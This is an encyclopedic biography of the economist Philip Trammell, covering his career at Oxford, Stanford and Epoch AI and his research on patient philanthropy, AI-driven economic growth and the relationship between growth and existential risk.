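# Philip Trammell's career and research: from the timing of philanthropy to the economics of AI

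## Education and appointments at Oxford, Stanford and Epoch AI

Philip Trammell is an economist who studies how advanced artificial intelligence could affect economic growth, wages and the risk of catastrophe. He previously studied when donors should give their money away. In mid-2026 he held posts at Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab and at Epoch AI, a research group that studies trends in AI.

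Philanthropists read Trammell for his research on patient philanthropy, the practice of investing charitable money in order to spend more of it later, possibly much later. That research prompted the creation of the Patient Philanthropy Fund, according to *Philip Trammell*, a short biography by the research organization Forethought. He also has readers among economists because he started early on the economics of AI, which many of them now study. When Epoch AI hosted him on its podcast in October 2025, it introduced him as someone who had thought about economic theory and AI for over five years, since well before the surge of interest in large language models. The *Annual Review of Economics* has accepted his survey of the subject, written with the economist Anton Korinek.

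### Brown and Oxford

Trammell graduated from Brown University in 2015, having majored in economics and mathematics, and won the prize for the year's best economics thesis. Wiblin, Lempel and Harris (2020), in *Phil Trammell on how becoming a ‘patient philanthropist’ might allow you to…*, gave these details when they interviewed him for the podcast of 80,000 Hours, an organization that advises people on careers that do good. He went on to Oxford for an MPhil, a master's degree, which he passed with distinction. There too he won the prize for best thesis, as Stanford HAI's *Philip Trammell* records. (HAI is Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence.)

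By the time of the 80,000 Hours interview, Trammell was a graduate student in economics at Oxford and had published in decision theory, the study of how a rational person should choose. His 2019 paper, *Fixed-point Solutions to the Regress Problem in Normative Uncertainty*, addresses a problem for anyone unsure which theory of right choice is correct. Such a person needs a rule for weighing the theories against each other, but may also be unsure about that rule and need another for choosing among rules, and so on without end. A fixed point would be a stage at which another round of doubt no longer changes the answer.

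His doctoral research moved closer to mainstream economics. Oxford Talks' *Philip Trammell* lists him as a speaker at a student workshop on microeconomic theory in May 2022 and again in March 2023, the second time on donors who differ in patience. His 2024 thesis, *Public goods in the short and long term*, consists of three papers on the private provision of public goods. A public good, such as a lighthouse, benefits people whether or not they paid for it, and its provision is private when individuals rather than governments decide how much to contribute. The standard difficulty is that everyone would like somebody else to pay. Charity has the same structure. If two donors both want fewer children to die of malaria, a gift from either one serves the aims of both, so each has some reason to wait for the other.

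The first of the three papers treats technological development and existential safety, roughly the avoidance of a catastrophe that kills everyone, as public goods, and considers how providing the first can bring about the second. The library catalogue lists Leopold Aschenbrenner as the thesis's other author, which fits this paper's subject, since he and Trammell wrote *Existential Risk and Growth* together.

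### The Global Priorities Institute

For much of his time at Oxford, Trammell also worked with the Global Priorities Institute (GPI), a university research institute that brought together philosophers, economists and psychologists. GPI gives its dates as 2018 to 2025, with its closure at the end of July 2025, although its *Our team* page lists the philosopher Hilary Greaves as director from 2017.

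The institute's field, global priorities research, is academic work on how people with limited resources can do the most good, judged impartially, so that a benefit does not count for more because it goes to the donor's friends or fellow citizens. 80,000 Hours (2017) gave examples of the field's questions in an interview with Michelle Hutchinson, who had moved to GPI after running Giving What We Can: how saving a life affects the world compared with the other things the same effort could achieve, and which policy victories governments should concentrate on. Economists could contribute because these questions are about allocating scarce resources, though the questions range far more widely than those economists usually study.

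Hutchinson was also a founding figure of effective altruism, a movement whose members try to use evidence and reasoning to find the best ways of helping others. GPI's purpose was partly to bring such questions into universities, where few people were working on them. It was debatable from the start whether this was worth the money, and the interview with Hutchinson covered the high cost of operating inside a university and whether it was better to persuade academics or ignore them. Over its seven years, the institute held 20 academic workshops, published a long series of working papers and ran a program for economists about to begin doctorates. Alumni of the program went on to departments such as those at Berkeley, Chicago and MIT.

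Trammell helped to write GPI's research agenda. In March 2020, Wiblin and colleagues wrote that he had spent the previous year there working on fundamental questions in effective altruism. On the Effective Altruism Forum, he called himself a research associate while he was a doctoral student. After he left for California, GPI listed him among its staff as a research affiliate (Stanford University).

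In an early forum comment, written less than a decade before GPI closed, Trammell said the institute was still holding unspent money while it decided which economists to recruit. He expected the field to grow as young economists came through, and said he would be rather surprised if in a decade or two there were no "Parfit Institute" (after the Oxford philosopher Derek Parfit) writing policy papers in Washington alongside the established think tanks.

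The institute's final publication list has five papers by Trammell, all marked as the work of an affiliate. Two are about patient giving, and a third, from 2024, is about ethical consumerism. The other two are the survey with Korinek and the paper with Aschenbrenner. He was therefore already writing about growth, AI and catastrophe within global priorities research before he moved to Stanford.

### The Digital Economy Lab

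Stanford HAI's biography describes Trammell as an "incoming postdoc" at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab who was completing his Oxford doctorate and was still affiliated with GPI. The lab studies how digital technology changes the economy. Erik Brynjolfsson, who holds a named professorship at Stanford, directs the lab, according to its *The AI Awakening*, which describes a course he teaches. Companies help fund the lab through sponsored research, donations and membership programs, and the lab lists Autodesk, Capgemini and Nasdaq among them.

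As a postdoc, Trammell worked with Brynjolfsson and with Charles I. (Chad) Jones, an economist of long-run growth at Stanford's business school. Jones was also a senior research affiliate of GPI. His paper *The A.I. Dilemma: Growth versus Existential Risk* covers much the same subject as Trammell's work with Aschenbrenner.

Trammell explained his choice of Stanford in a statement published by the Stanford Digital Economy Lab. He considers Stanford the best university in the world for academic research on innovation, technology and long-run growth. He added that the Bay Area is where advances in AI, and in many of the other technologies likely to drive that growth, are "unfolding day to day". He called the lab "a remarkably fertile place" for studying the questions that new technology raises, because it keeps close ties with both the academics and the technologists.

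His main research there concerns full automation, where machines can do essentially all work and production no longer needs human labor. With Brynjolfsson and others, he studies which economy-wide trends to expect early in a transition to full automation and how far they are already visible. This part of the program can in principle be checked against data, while most of the rest is theory.

He works on two further problems, with Jones and on his own. One is how far research and development depends on serial experiments, meaning experiments that must wait for the results of earlier ones. When a medical trial has to follow its patients for five years before anyone can design the next one, adding more scientists, human or artificial, does not shorten the wait. If much of research is like this, automating researchers would speed up technology less than one would expect from their number. The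 other problem is how the speed and order in which technologies arrive affect human welfare and the risk of catastrophe. A society is safer if it learns to make vaccines quickly before anyone learns to engineer a virus than if the discoveries come in the reverse order.

In August 2025 Trammell and Zach Mazlish, an Oxford doctoral student in economics, brought much of this material together in a two-week summer course. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's account of the course, *The Economics of Transformative AI*, opens with three claims people make about advanced AI: that it will greatly accelerate growth, displace labor, and risk existential catastrophe. The organizers aimed mainly to give students the tools to assess the first two. Trammell gave most of the lectures, and the other lecturers included Mazlish, Jones and Brynjolfsson.

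After an optional weekend of revision, the course spent its first week adding AI to standard models of growth. It began with task-based models, which treat production as a set of tasks, each done by a person or a machine, and automation as the transfer of tasks from people to machines. The lectures then covered the automation of production, which raises output directly, and the automation of research, which adds to the ideas that raise output everywhere, first separately and then together. The title of another lecture, "Full automation and the Malthusian past", refers to the long period in which population growth absorbed most gains in production.

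The second week covered finance, inequality, the governance of AI and the trade-off between growth and existential risk. The third claim got a good deal of attention after all, with two lectures on existential risk and another on AI safety. One lecture on social welfare drew on an appendix to Trammell's paper with Aschenbrenner, and several others used his then-unfinished work.

Of the 48 students who attended, 32 were doing or about to start doctorates in economics, 13 were researchers or research assistants at universities and think tanks, two were undergraduates, and one was a doctoral student in computer science. A large majority told the organizers they would strongly recommend the course. They also asked for a session on AI like the economics review at the start, and for a clearer link between the small-scale effects of AI that economists can measure today and the large-scale models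 of what may happen if AI greatly advances. The second request reflects a weakness in the field and is close to the question Trammell was pursuing with Brynjolfsson. The lab did not repeat the course in summer 2026, but it left the slides and most of the recordings publicly available online.

Trammell has since moved up from his postdoctoral post, and his Stanford profile lists him as a Social Science Research Scholar at the lab. The change came sometime between the 2025 course and June 2026, when an interviewer introduced him as a research scholar.

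### Epoch AI

Trammell was still at Stanford when he recorded the Epoch podcast as a guest in October 2025. His earliest piece for Epoch is dated 9 June 2026, so he probably joined between those dates. He then published two research reports in July and August, the second with three colleagues.

Trammell's exact title at Epoch AI is uncertain. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel introduced him as "Head of Economics at Epoch" when interviewing him and Alex Imas of Google DeepMind in June 2026. Epoch AI describes him as a senior researcher on its own page, *Phil Trammell*, and Forethought calls him an economist at Epoch. An employer's own description is usually the better evidence. The list of his work on Epoch's page runs to 24 August 2026, which might suggest that "senior researcher" is also the more recent title, but organizations often add to such lists without revising the biography. Trammell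 was also present when Patel introduced him as head of economics. Both titles may be correct, since a senior researcher can lead a small economics team.

### Some economic terms

A few concepts recur throughout Trammell's research. Pure time preference means valuing a benefit less merely because it comes later. Someone who prefers a free dinner tonight to an equally good and equally certain one next year has it, while someone who chooses tonight only because the restaurant might close is responding to risk. The rate of pure time preference is the yearly percentage by which the value falls, and a patient person has a low rate. The labor share and the capital share are the parts of national income that go to workers as wages and to the owners of capital, such as machines, buildings and companies. If a bakery has $100 left after paying for flour and electricity, and $60 goes to the bakers and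 $40 to the owners of the shop and ovens, its labor share is 60 percent, which is about the figure Patel gives for the whole economy. Capital and labor are gross complements if more capital lowers the capital share, and gross substitutes if it raises that share. If a taxi firm with ten drivers and ten cars buys five more cars, the extra cars stand idle without drivers. Drivers are then scarce and can bargain for higher pay, so the owners' share of the takings falls. If the new cars drive themselves, each brings in fares without another wage, and the owners' share rises. In general, doubling capital raises the capital share if the return on each unit, relative to the wage, falls by less than half, and lowers the share if it falls by more. Trammell argued in an interview with Forethought that full automation would turn capital and labor into gross substitutes.

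## Research on when philanthropists should spend

Trammell's research on giving starts from the idea that most people have some pure time preference, meaning they value welfare less simply because it comes later, while a donor may care equally about people whenever they live. Interest rates reflect most people's preference. In his 2020 interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he explained how such a donor gains by waiting. Suppose savings earn 6 percent a year, and making someone better off by a given amount costs 4 percent more each year because people are getting richer. Savers who are content with 6 percent must then be discounting their own future welfare by about 2 percent a year. A donor who does not discount it can do about 2 percent more good by waiting a year, and the advantage compounds. Land prices suggest how large it can become. A 100-year lease costs about 90 percent as much as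 owning the land outright, so someone who buys the land and leases it out for a century in effect pays a tenth of the price for all the years after that.

The donor also needs a rule for how much to give each year, which depends on how quickly extra spending loses its value. Trammell uses isoelastic utility, in which the value of spending x in a year is x^(1−η)/(1−η), or the logarithm of x when η equals 1. Each 1 percent rise in spending then lowers the value of a further dollar by about η percent, however much the donor already spends. For a lone funder with discount rate δ and interest rate r, the best share of the fund to spend each year is (rη − r + δ)/η. *Estimating the philanthropic discount rate* traces this result to the economist Frank Ramsey in 1928 and credits Trammell with the formulation. When η equals 1, the share is δ, so a donor with a discount rate of 1 percent spends 1 percent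 of the fund a year. The discount rate includes the yearly risk of human extinction and the risk that somebody seizes or misuses the money. In 2020, Trammell roughly estimated that effective altruists were spending about 5 percent of their assets a year, which seemed to him a little high.

### Funders who differ in patience

Governments, foundations and individuals often fund the same public good, but they give different weight to the future. Even the discount rates that governments publish for evaluating their own projects differ between countries. Economists had studied repeated contributions to public goods at length, but had almost always assumed that all contributors were equally patient. Trammell (2021), in *Dynamic public good provision under time preference heterogeneity*, dropped that assumption and found that even slight differences in patience greatly change the outcome.

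His model has a single public good, whose value at each moment is an isoelastic function of total spending on it. Each funder has a fixed budget for the good, can invest unspent money at interest, and plans over an unlimited future. The funders therefore decide only when to give, and they disagree only about how much to discount later benefits.

In the simplest versions of Trammell's model, the impatient funders pay for everything up to some date and the patient ones pay for everything after it. The impatient funders care most about the early years and spend so heavily on them that an extra dollar from a patient funder would do little there, while the later years have almost no money. The impatient funders don't pay for those later years because they put little value on them and know that somebody else will cover them. Economists had already found the same pattern among donors who choose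 between causes at a single moment. If one donor slightly prefers the opera and another the theater, each may end up paying only for their favorite, although both enjoy both.

A worked illustration shows how long the patient funder might wait. Let d and p be the impatient and patient rates of pure time preference, and I and P the two budgets. Utility is logarithmic, and both sides commit to their schedules at the start. Each side then wants spending to grow at the interest rate minus its own rate of time preference. Total spending cannot jump at the handover date T. If it jumped up, the patient funder would do better to move some money earlier, and if it fell, the impatient funders would do better to move some later. Together with the two budgets, this gives

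T = (1/d) ln(1 + (d/p)(I/P)).

In this case, T does not depend on the interest rate. With d at 2 percent, p at 0.1 percent (the rate used in the Stern Review, a British report on the economics of climate change) and 1 percent of the money held by the patient funder, T is about 380 years. If the patient funder starts with half the money, the wait is about 150 years, and with 99 percent, it is nine years. The figures are sensitive to η. If η is 2 instead of 1 and investments earn 5 percent, the funder with 1 percent of the money waits about 140 years. Even that is a very long wait, consistent with Trammell's own conclusion that impartial patient philanthropists should, in at least some circumstances, invest for centuries, until they hold a substantial share of the world's wealth.

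A patient funder gains the most from waiting, relative to its budget, when its share of total funding is smallest. If the patient funder in the 380-year case instead spent at the others' pace, total spending would be only about 1 percent higher in each year before the handover. But a century after the handover, it would be less than a sixth of what the waiting funder could have provided, and after two centuries about one forty-fourth. Waiting reduces early spending very little because the funder's money is a small part of the total at first, but in the distant future it is nearly all of it. Trammell measures this gain as the share of its budget that the funder would give up to be free to follow a patient schedule. That share approaches the whole budget as the patient share of the money shrinks toward zero, but this does not hold for an unusually impatient funder.

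The two sides may not be able to commit at the same time, so Trammell also considers what happens if the impatient funders commit first. They know that the patient funder will step in whenever their money runs out, so they spend faster and stop sooner. In the illustration, the patient funder takes over after about 330 years instead of about 380. He is most interested in a third version, where nobody commits and each funder can react at any moment to what everyone has given so far. The impatient side has a similar advantage there. The versions with commitment have a single equilibrium, which is inefficient because another schedule would suit both sides better. Both sides benefit from gifts made around the handover, but each counts only its own benefit, so they give too little then. When nobody commits, there are many equilibria, some of them efficient, because funders can make their later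 giving depend on how the others have behaved.

A patient funder could also pay the others to slow down. In the interview, Trammell gave the example of promising to match whatever others spend on a cause in 20 years' time, which would give them a reason to hold some money back. *Discounting for patient philanthropists* (Trammell 2020), a forerunner of the 2021 paper, allowed for such subsidies and for changes over time in interest rates and the cost of the public good. He found that a patient philanthropist often does best to invest everything until rich enough to subsidize the others into following the philanthropist's preferred schedule. He concluded that, on standard assumptions, patient philanthropists should invest most of their resources in most circumstances, whether they hope to help people soon or to improve the long-term future.

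### Payout rules and the Patient Philanthropy Fund

The research bears on an American dispute about donor-advised funds. A donor who puts money into one cannot take it back for personal use, but can let it grow tax-free and decide later which charities will receive it. By 2021 these funds held almost $150 billion in the United States. Contributions to them had grown faster than charitable giving as a whole, and payments out had not kept pace. Critics accused the donors of withholding money from charity or even evading tax. In June 2021 Senators Angus King and Charles Grassley introduced the Accelerating Charitable Efforts (ACE) Act, which would have imposed payout requirements on the funds.

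Trammell pointed out that patient donors who think others are spending too fast would be expected to let their balances grow. A minimum payout could prevent such donors from achieving most of what they hope to. American foundations must already pay out at least 5 percent of their assets a year, although charitable trusts need not. A fund that earns 5 percent after inflation and pays out 5 percent never grows, so it could not follow the patient strategy. But the model shows only that a donor could have a good reason to let a fund build up. Many account holders may just not have got round to choosing a charity. The loss from a minimum payout is also judged by the patient donor's values, and a senator who wants more money to reach people now would see the faster spending as a gain.

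The idea had already reached donors through the 80,000 Hours podcast, where Wiblin introduced it as possibly one of the biggest ideas to come out of effective altruism. Trammell was more tentative. He saw about a one in three chance that within five years he would think he should have recommended less saving. He noted that saving, unlike spending, can be reversed later. The interview came out as COVID-19 was spreading, and he advised patient donors not to treat the pandemic as the time to spend. He expected most of its damage to fall within a few years, and thought governments and impatient donors would therefore fund the response anyway.

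Founders Pledge, a charity that helps entrepreneurs give their money away, then set up the Patient Philanthropy Fund along these lines. Its *Announcing the Patient Philanthropy Fund* describes nearly two years of preparation and $1 million in initial contributions. Trammell sits on the fund's management committee, according to Founders Pledge's *Patient Philanthropy Fund*. The fund has about $3.2 million invested, at first in a low-cost global stock index fund. It is to become an independent charity after ten years or once it reaches $100 million. Until then, it makes one small grant a year, worth less than 1 percent of its assets, to keep its managers in practice. The 2025 grant was $5,393 to METR, which measures how fast AI capabilities are advancing.

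### Objections to giving later

A fund that waits for centuries may lose its money to governments or thieves, or later trustees may spend it on things the founder would have disliked. Trammell made what he called a cursory study of institutions from the past thousand years that had clear aims and were meant to last. He estimated the combined risk at about half a percent a year, which implies a typical life of 200 years. At that rate, a fund has about a 15 percent chance of lasting the 380 years in the illustration. If only the patient funder faces the risk, and it works like extra impatience, p rises to 0.6 percent and the wait shortens to about 290 years. If the added risk raises p to the impatient rate, the argument for waiting no longer holds.

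His reply relies on uncertainty about the rate. Suppose a fund is equally likely to face no risk or a risk of 1 percent a year. Its chance of lasting 500 years is about one in two, compared with about one in twelve for a fund known to face a risk of half a percent a year. Most of the expected value therefore comes from the possibility that the risk is very low. The arithmetic is sound, but the argument requires a real chance that some institutions are almost perfectly safe, and the survival of a few foundations and religious bodies is weak evidence for that.

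The danger may also grow with the fund. Trammell brought up the waqfs, charitable endowments under Islamic law that, as he remembered it, came to hold roughly 10 to 25 percent of some Middle Eastern economies. Many carried out their founders' wishes for a long time, but the institution eventually succumbed to expropriation and the First World War. He suggested that many donors' separate funds would be a less tempting target than one enormous fund. Separate funds could still provoke a law against all of them, and judging by the ACE Act, politicians may act long before patient donors own much of the economy.

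Other critics think donors have better opportunities now. The world's poorest people are getting richer, and the cost of helping them may rise faster than investments grow. Trammell thinks this can be true for years but not indefinitely, because at some point it would become cheaper to help somebody else, even ordinary investors in rich countries. To set a limit on how long the objection could hold, he worked out an extreme case for Wiblin and colleagues. After 279 years of 2 percent growth, such investors would be about 250 times richer than today, but a fund earning 4.4 percent would be 165,000 times larger. On utilitarian assumptions, giving the fund to those investors would do more good than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people now. He did not recommend this, and the result holds only if extra money still improves the lives of people that rich.

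He gave a similar answer to people who hope that the benefits of a gift will multiply. If the benefits of a school grew faster than the interest rate for centuries, the school would eventually account for most of the region's economy. Recruiting new donors can earn a higher return than the stock market, and he counted it as investment, provided the recruits are also willing to wait and do not spend everything the next year. He made an exception for research into how to do good, which he said might well be worth more now than later.

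A donor who believes that humanity is living through its most important centuries could still have reason to wait. If they expect 400 critical years, they could invest for 350 of them and have far more to spend in the last 50. Spending heavily today is justified only if this year or this decade is exceptional.

Bouchard (2025), in *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, asks why the donor should invest the money rather than the recipients. If a charity gives $10 billion to poor people now and they put it into an index fund earning 7 percent, it grows just as fast. If they would rather spend it, a donor who waits is overriding their choice. Trammell would answer that preferring to have something sooner is not the same as being better off with it sooner. In the interview, he complained that economists confuse the two. His answer is more persuasive about future generations, who have no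 say in what today's recipients do, than about the recipients' own lives.

The economist Robin Hanson made part of the case for waiting before Trammell did, arguing for saving over centuries, and Trammell credited him in the interview. Hanson argued that positive interest rates are enough to justify waiting. Trammell, considering gifts that raise people's consumption, argues that waiting is better only if interest rates include pure time preference. If investments earn 3 percent and the cost of helping people also rises by 3 percent, a funder gains nothing by waiting. Trammell departs further from Hanson in analyzing how patient and impatient funders respond to each other.

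Trammell thought that if his argument failed, the most likely reason was that people have no pure time preference. They may prefer money now because the future is uncertain, in which case part of the return on savings is payment for taking risks, and a patient donor would have to take the same risks to earn it. Trammell acknowledged research supporting this view, including a 2017 paper by Xavier Gabaix and David Laibson, but judged that the evidence on balance favored real impatience. He cited a 2016 study by Clark and colleagues, in which impatience explained more of the differences in people's retirement saving than risk tolerance did. When a commenter found it odd that financial advisers never ask clients for their rate of time preference, Trammell replied that they do so indirectly by asking how much a client wants to have by 65.

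This objection weakens the 2021 paper less than it weakens the argument from interest rates. The paper's division into early and late funders requires only that some funders discount the future more than others, and official discount rates show that they do. Even if ordinary savers were perfectly patient, a donor could still have reason to wait while an impatient government paid for the early years.

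### Whether AI changes the answer

In 2020 Trammell thought AI could strengthen or weaken the case for waiting to spend. It might raise investment returns, find better uses for the money, and help a fund last by making property more secure and keeping trustees to the founder's aims. But it could also cause a catastrophe that donors today might help prevent, or make everyone so rich that later philanthropy had little left to do. He agreed that anyone who expects AI to transform society within about a decade should see a brief and important opportunity to spend now. If the transformation was further off, he thought the answer became unclear again.

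He also said that the opportunity to profit from other people's impatience might not last. Patient investors save more, so they could come to own nearly everything, and interest rates would then reflect little impatience to exploit. In a later essay, he and Patel similarly argued that after full automation the most patient investors would come to own most wealth.

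## Papers on AI-driven growth and existential risk with Korinek and Aschenbrenner

Whether AI would enrich a patient fund or leave it with little to fund depends partly on how AI affects economic growth. Trammell and Anton Korinek surveyed that question in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, which GPI first released in October 2020. Korinek studied financial crises until 2015, when he saw how quickly AI was improving, became a father and decided to change subjects. Cole (2026), in *One Economist's Case for Taking AI Seriously*, describes him as a professor at the University of Virginia who also heads research on transformative AI at Anthropic, which develops the Claude models.

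### How the survey's conclusions became firmer

Trammell and Korinek (2020) called the first version of their survey a guide to "the vast range of possibilities", and they were still revising it in February 2023. They wrote that AI could make growth accelerate without limit or turn negative, that wages could rise or fall, and that even the labor share could rise. The National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued a new version in October 2023, in which Trammell and Korinek (2023) wrote that automating production "typically speeds up growth and lowers the labor share". In their September 2025 revision, they concluded that fully automating production would "robustly" have both effects, on a dramatic scale. The survey appeared in the 2026 volume of the *Annual Review of Economics*, according to its NBER page.

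Trammell and Korinek are more confident in the 2025 revision partly because they address a narrower question. The earlier versions covered many things AI might do, including merely making machines more productive. In a standard model, that raises the labor share because workers become the scarce input. The 2025 revision uses "transformative AI" only for AI that makes capital a close enough substitute for labor to drive growth on its own. Much of the conclusion follows from that definition. They don't estimate how likely such AI is.

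### Automating production

In industrialized countries, economic growth per person and labor's share of income have stayed roughly constant for long periods, as the economist Nicholas Kaldor pointed out in 1957. Machines have needed workers, so adding machines could not sustain growth without technology that made each worker more productive. In rich countries, that technology has improved by about 2 percent a year.

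The simplest model of full automation removes the need for workers:

Y = AK + BL.

Here Y is output, K the number of machines, L the number of workers, and A and B what each machine and each worker produces. Since machines can build other machines, A is also the number of machines that one machine can build in a year. Suppose machines produce $40 of every $100 of output, workers produce $60, and the number of machines doubles every five years. After 25 years, the machines produce $1,280 and the workers still produce $60. Output has grown more than thirteenfold, and labor's share of it has fallen from 60 percent to under 5 percent. If engineers also keep improving the machines, the growth rate rises, because each generation of machines builds the next one faster. Owners could slow this by consuming more and reinvesting less, but on standard assumptions about preferences, saving would not fall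 fast enough to stop the acceleration.

Rapid growth can, however, coexist with a constant labor share if robots can build robots but consumer goods still need human work. This case requires the elasticity of substitution in making consumer goods to be exactly one, so Trammell and Korinek set it aside.

They also argue that full automation does not depend on rapid progress in AI. No one would buy a $10 million robot today, even if it could do any job. But if ordinary technological progress keeps raising wages and the robot's price stays the same, the robot will eventually cost less than the workers it replaces. Trammell and Korinek therefore expect fast growth and a falling labor share at some point, whether or not there are signs in today's data that the change is near.

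A common objection is that land, energy and minerals would run short. Trammell and Korinek reply that natural resources earn less than 5 percent of income, and that humanity uses energy less than one five-thousandth as fast as sunlight delivers it to the earth's surface. To allow for some drag on growth anyway, they add an input in fixed supply, which they call land. Let a be the share of income that goes to inputs people can accumulate, g_A the growth rate of technology and g_Y the growth rate of output. If people invest a steady fraction of output, the accumulated inputs eventually grow as fast as output does. Then g_Y = g_A + a·g_Y, which gives

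g_Y = g_A/(1 − a).

Before automation, a is capital's share of income alone, about 33 percent, because the model holds the number of workers fixed. After full automation, machines do the workers' part, and a is the share of income not going to land, which is 95 percent. If technology improves by 1 percent a year, full automation raises growth from 1.5 percent to 20 percent a year.

That figure is sensitive to land's share of income. If land earned 10 percent, growth would be 10 percent. The figure is also a long-run rate, which the economy might approach slowly. Suppose people save a quarter of their income, capital wears out at 5 percent a year, and the capital stock starts at three times annual output. If machines took over all work at once but each unit of capital produced no more than before, growth would start at about 4 percent and take about 55 years to reach 8 percent. It would get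 there sooner if robots quickly raised the output of each unit of capital.

### Why wages may rise or fall

In the simple model, a worker always produces B, so wages stagnate however rich the owners of machines become. If people and machines are imperfect substitutes, wages can rise rapidly even while labor's share of income falls toward zero. Trammell and Korinek compare the machines to immigrants. Newcomers with the same skills as everyone else leave wages unchanged once the economy has built enough equipment for them. If the newcomers' skills differ, the total pay of existing workers rises, though pay may fall in the occupations where the newcomers are best.

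As robots that work alone improve, companies may also spend more on them and less on tools for their staff, who then produce less. If equipment earns a third of the income in the part of the economy that employs people, wages fall unless technology there improves more than half as fast as the robots do. A shortage of land makes the outlook worse. When machines are perfect substitutes for people and only the machines improve, more and more machines occupy the same land and wages fall toward zero.

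Automation could raise wages for a long time before lowering them. When machines take over tasks one at a time, people concentrate on the tasks that remain, and each worker becomes more valuable. In a model of this kind that Korinek and Donghyun Suh fitted to economic data, wages rise at first, then fall and stagnate at a low level as automation finishes. Trammell and Korinek caution that the same data are consistent with a different final wage, because nobody can separately observe how much technology has raised the productivity of workers and of machines.

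The historical evidence is also inconclusive. Cars replaced horses and motorboats replaced sailboats, but total spending on horses and sailboats has not dwindled to nothing. Korinek conjectures that people may keep paying for human childcare, sport, art and religious services, but economic theory cannot predict what such services will cost.

### Automating research

If AI automated research while production still needed people, the effect on growth would be less certain. Research gets harder as technology advances. Nicholas Bloom and colleagues estimate that research effort has had to grow about three times as fast as the productivity it yields. With automated research, a 1 percent improvement in technology raises output by about 1 percent, which allows about 1 percent more research, but the next improvement of the same size needs 3 percent more. This feedback fades unless the population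 grows. On this estimate, automating research would raise long-run growth only from a third to a half of the population growth rate.

The estimate may be a poor guide to AI. The efficiency of computer chips has grown about five times as fast as the workforce that improves it. If chip research depended only on chips, growth could easily become explosive. Companies could also run many copies of the best AI researcher, whereas hiring more people usually means accepting less able ones. But growth could be slower if researchers need data that only a larger economy generates, or if companies stop funding inventions that competitors surpass within weeks. Trammell later returned to another possible obstacle, the difficulty of doing many pieces of research at once.

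Even a temporary burst of research could matter a great deal. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI software matched the efficiency of the human brain, the Nvidia chips in use in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling about every ten months. A virtual workforce that large might soon find ways to automate production as well. If research and production were both automated, output in most versions of the model would grow hyperbolically, becoming infinite by a fixed date. Physical limits would prevent that, but growth could accelerate for a long time before they took effect.

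None of this had appeared in national statistics when Trammell and Korinek revised the survey. Capital and labor were still gross complements, growth was not rising, and the supply chains for robots and computers showed little sign of explosive growth. In September 2026 Korinek told Cole that AI was still invisible in the macroeconomic data. He also described newer work, with a stronger result than the survey's, in which fully automating AI research could produce a growth explosion in as little as three years.

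### Aschenbrenner and the origins of *Existential Risk and Growth*

The survey discusses catastrophe only briefly, in its conclusion, but Trammell was already involved in research on whether growth makes catastrophe more likely. In 2019 he supervised Leopold Aschenbrenner, then at Columbia University, who was a summer research fellow at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. In *Existential Risk and Growth* (2019), Aschenbrenner thanks Trammell for his "generous mentorship". Aschenbrenner later worked at OpenAI, and in 2024 he published *Situational Awareness*, a 165-page essay predicting human-level AI by the late 2020s (Faster, Please!, *AI acceleration*). By the end of that year he was at Situational Awareness LP, an investment firm.

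In Aschenbrenner's draft, society divides its workers and scientists between consumption and safety. The hazard rate rises with total consumption and falls with total spending on safety. If safety spending affects the hazard rate at least as strongly as consumption does, risk eventually falls. If consumption has a somewhat stronger effect, risk rises and then falls as people become richer and spend more on safety. If its effect is much stronger, catastrophe may be unavoidable. GPI published a version as a working paper in 2020. The philosopher David Thorstad objected that technology, rather than consumption, plausibly causes the most worrying risks, according to *Summary*, an online digest of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*.

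In *Existential Risk and Growth* (December 2024), Trammell and Aschenbrenner model technology itself as a source of danger. They argue that speeding up technology across the board usually lowers the chance that an existential catastrophe ever happens, even if it raises the risk in the short run.

### How faster technology could lower total risk

Faster progress shortens the time humanity spends at each dangerous level of technology. Suppose the hazard is 0.2 percent a year and humanity needs 100 years to reach a safe level. The risk along the way is 1 − e^(−0.002 × 100), or 18 percent. If humanity gets there in 50 years, the risk is 9.5 percent.

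This arithmetic holds only if moving faster doesn't raise the yearly hazard at a given level of technology, and if the hazard eventually falls toward zero. If it never does, a catastrophe is certain in the long run at any speed. Stopping technological progress would not help either, because at 0.2 percent a year humanity would have only a 14 percent chance of lasting 1,000 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner imagine a shock that returned the world to 1924. The yearly danger might be lower at first, but people would have to live through the nuclear standoffs of the twentieth century again.

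Growth could also make the world safer by making people willing to pay more for safety. In the 2024 model, the hazard rate is proportional to A^α·x^β, where A is the level of technology and x is the fraction of possible consumption that society enjoys. Society gives up the rest for safety, for example by banning a risky product or paying for pandemic detection. Better technology directly raises the hazard, but because β is larger than α, society can become safer by holding its consumption steady and devoting all further gains to safety.

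A planner chooses x, weighing consumption against survival. γ measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, as η did for extra spending in Trammell's research on giving. If γ is above 1, an extra 1 percent of consumption matters less as people get richer, while survival remains worth at least as much as before. For example, if γ is 1.5 and consumption quadruples, another 1 percent is worth half as much, so in the long run the planner accepts only about half the yearly hazard. Risk therefore rises while society is poor and falls once it is rich, a pattern Trammell and Aschenbrenner call an existential risk Kuznets curve, after a similar one in pollution. If γ is 1 or less, the hazard doesn't fall fast enough, so a catastrophe is eventually certain and faster growth can bring it forward.

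The planner doesn't have to care much about the distant future, because a permanent rise in wealth affects safety policy much as a proportional cut in the planner's discount rate would. In Trammell's model of philanthropy, patient donors had to provide for the years that impatient funders neglected, but in this model growth leads even an impatient government to protect those years.

To illustrate the curve, Trammell and Aschenbrenner ran a simulation in which the hazard is about 0.1 percent a year today and starts to fall after about 25 years. In the simulation, humanity has a 65 percent chance of surviving from today onward, and jumping ten years ahead in technology raises that chance by about 0.7 percentage points. They chose some of the numbers to make the curve easy to see, so the 65 percent is not a forecast.

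### When the result fails

The argument is weaker if the danger comes from developing new technologies rather than from having them. If each experiment carries a fixed risk, doing the experiments twice as fast doubles the yearly hazard for half as long, so total risk stays the same. If simultaneous experiments make each other more dangerous, speed raises total risk unless society adds enough safety measures to offset it. Some precautions, such as monitoring a city's wastewater for new diseases, can cover many experiments, but others, such as protective equipment, have to be bought for each laboratory.

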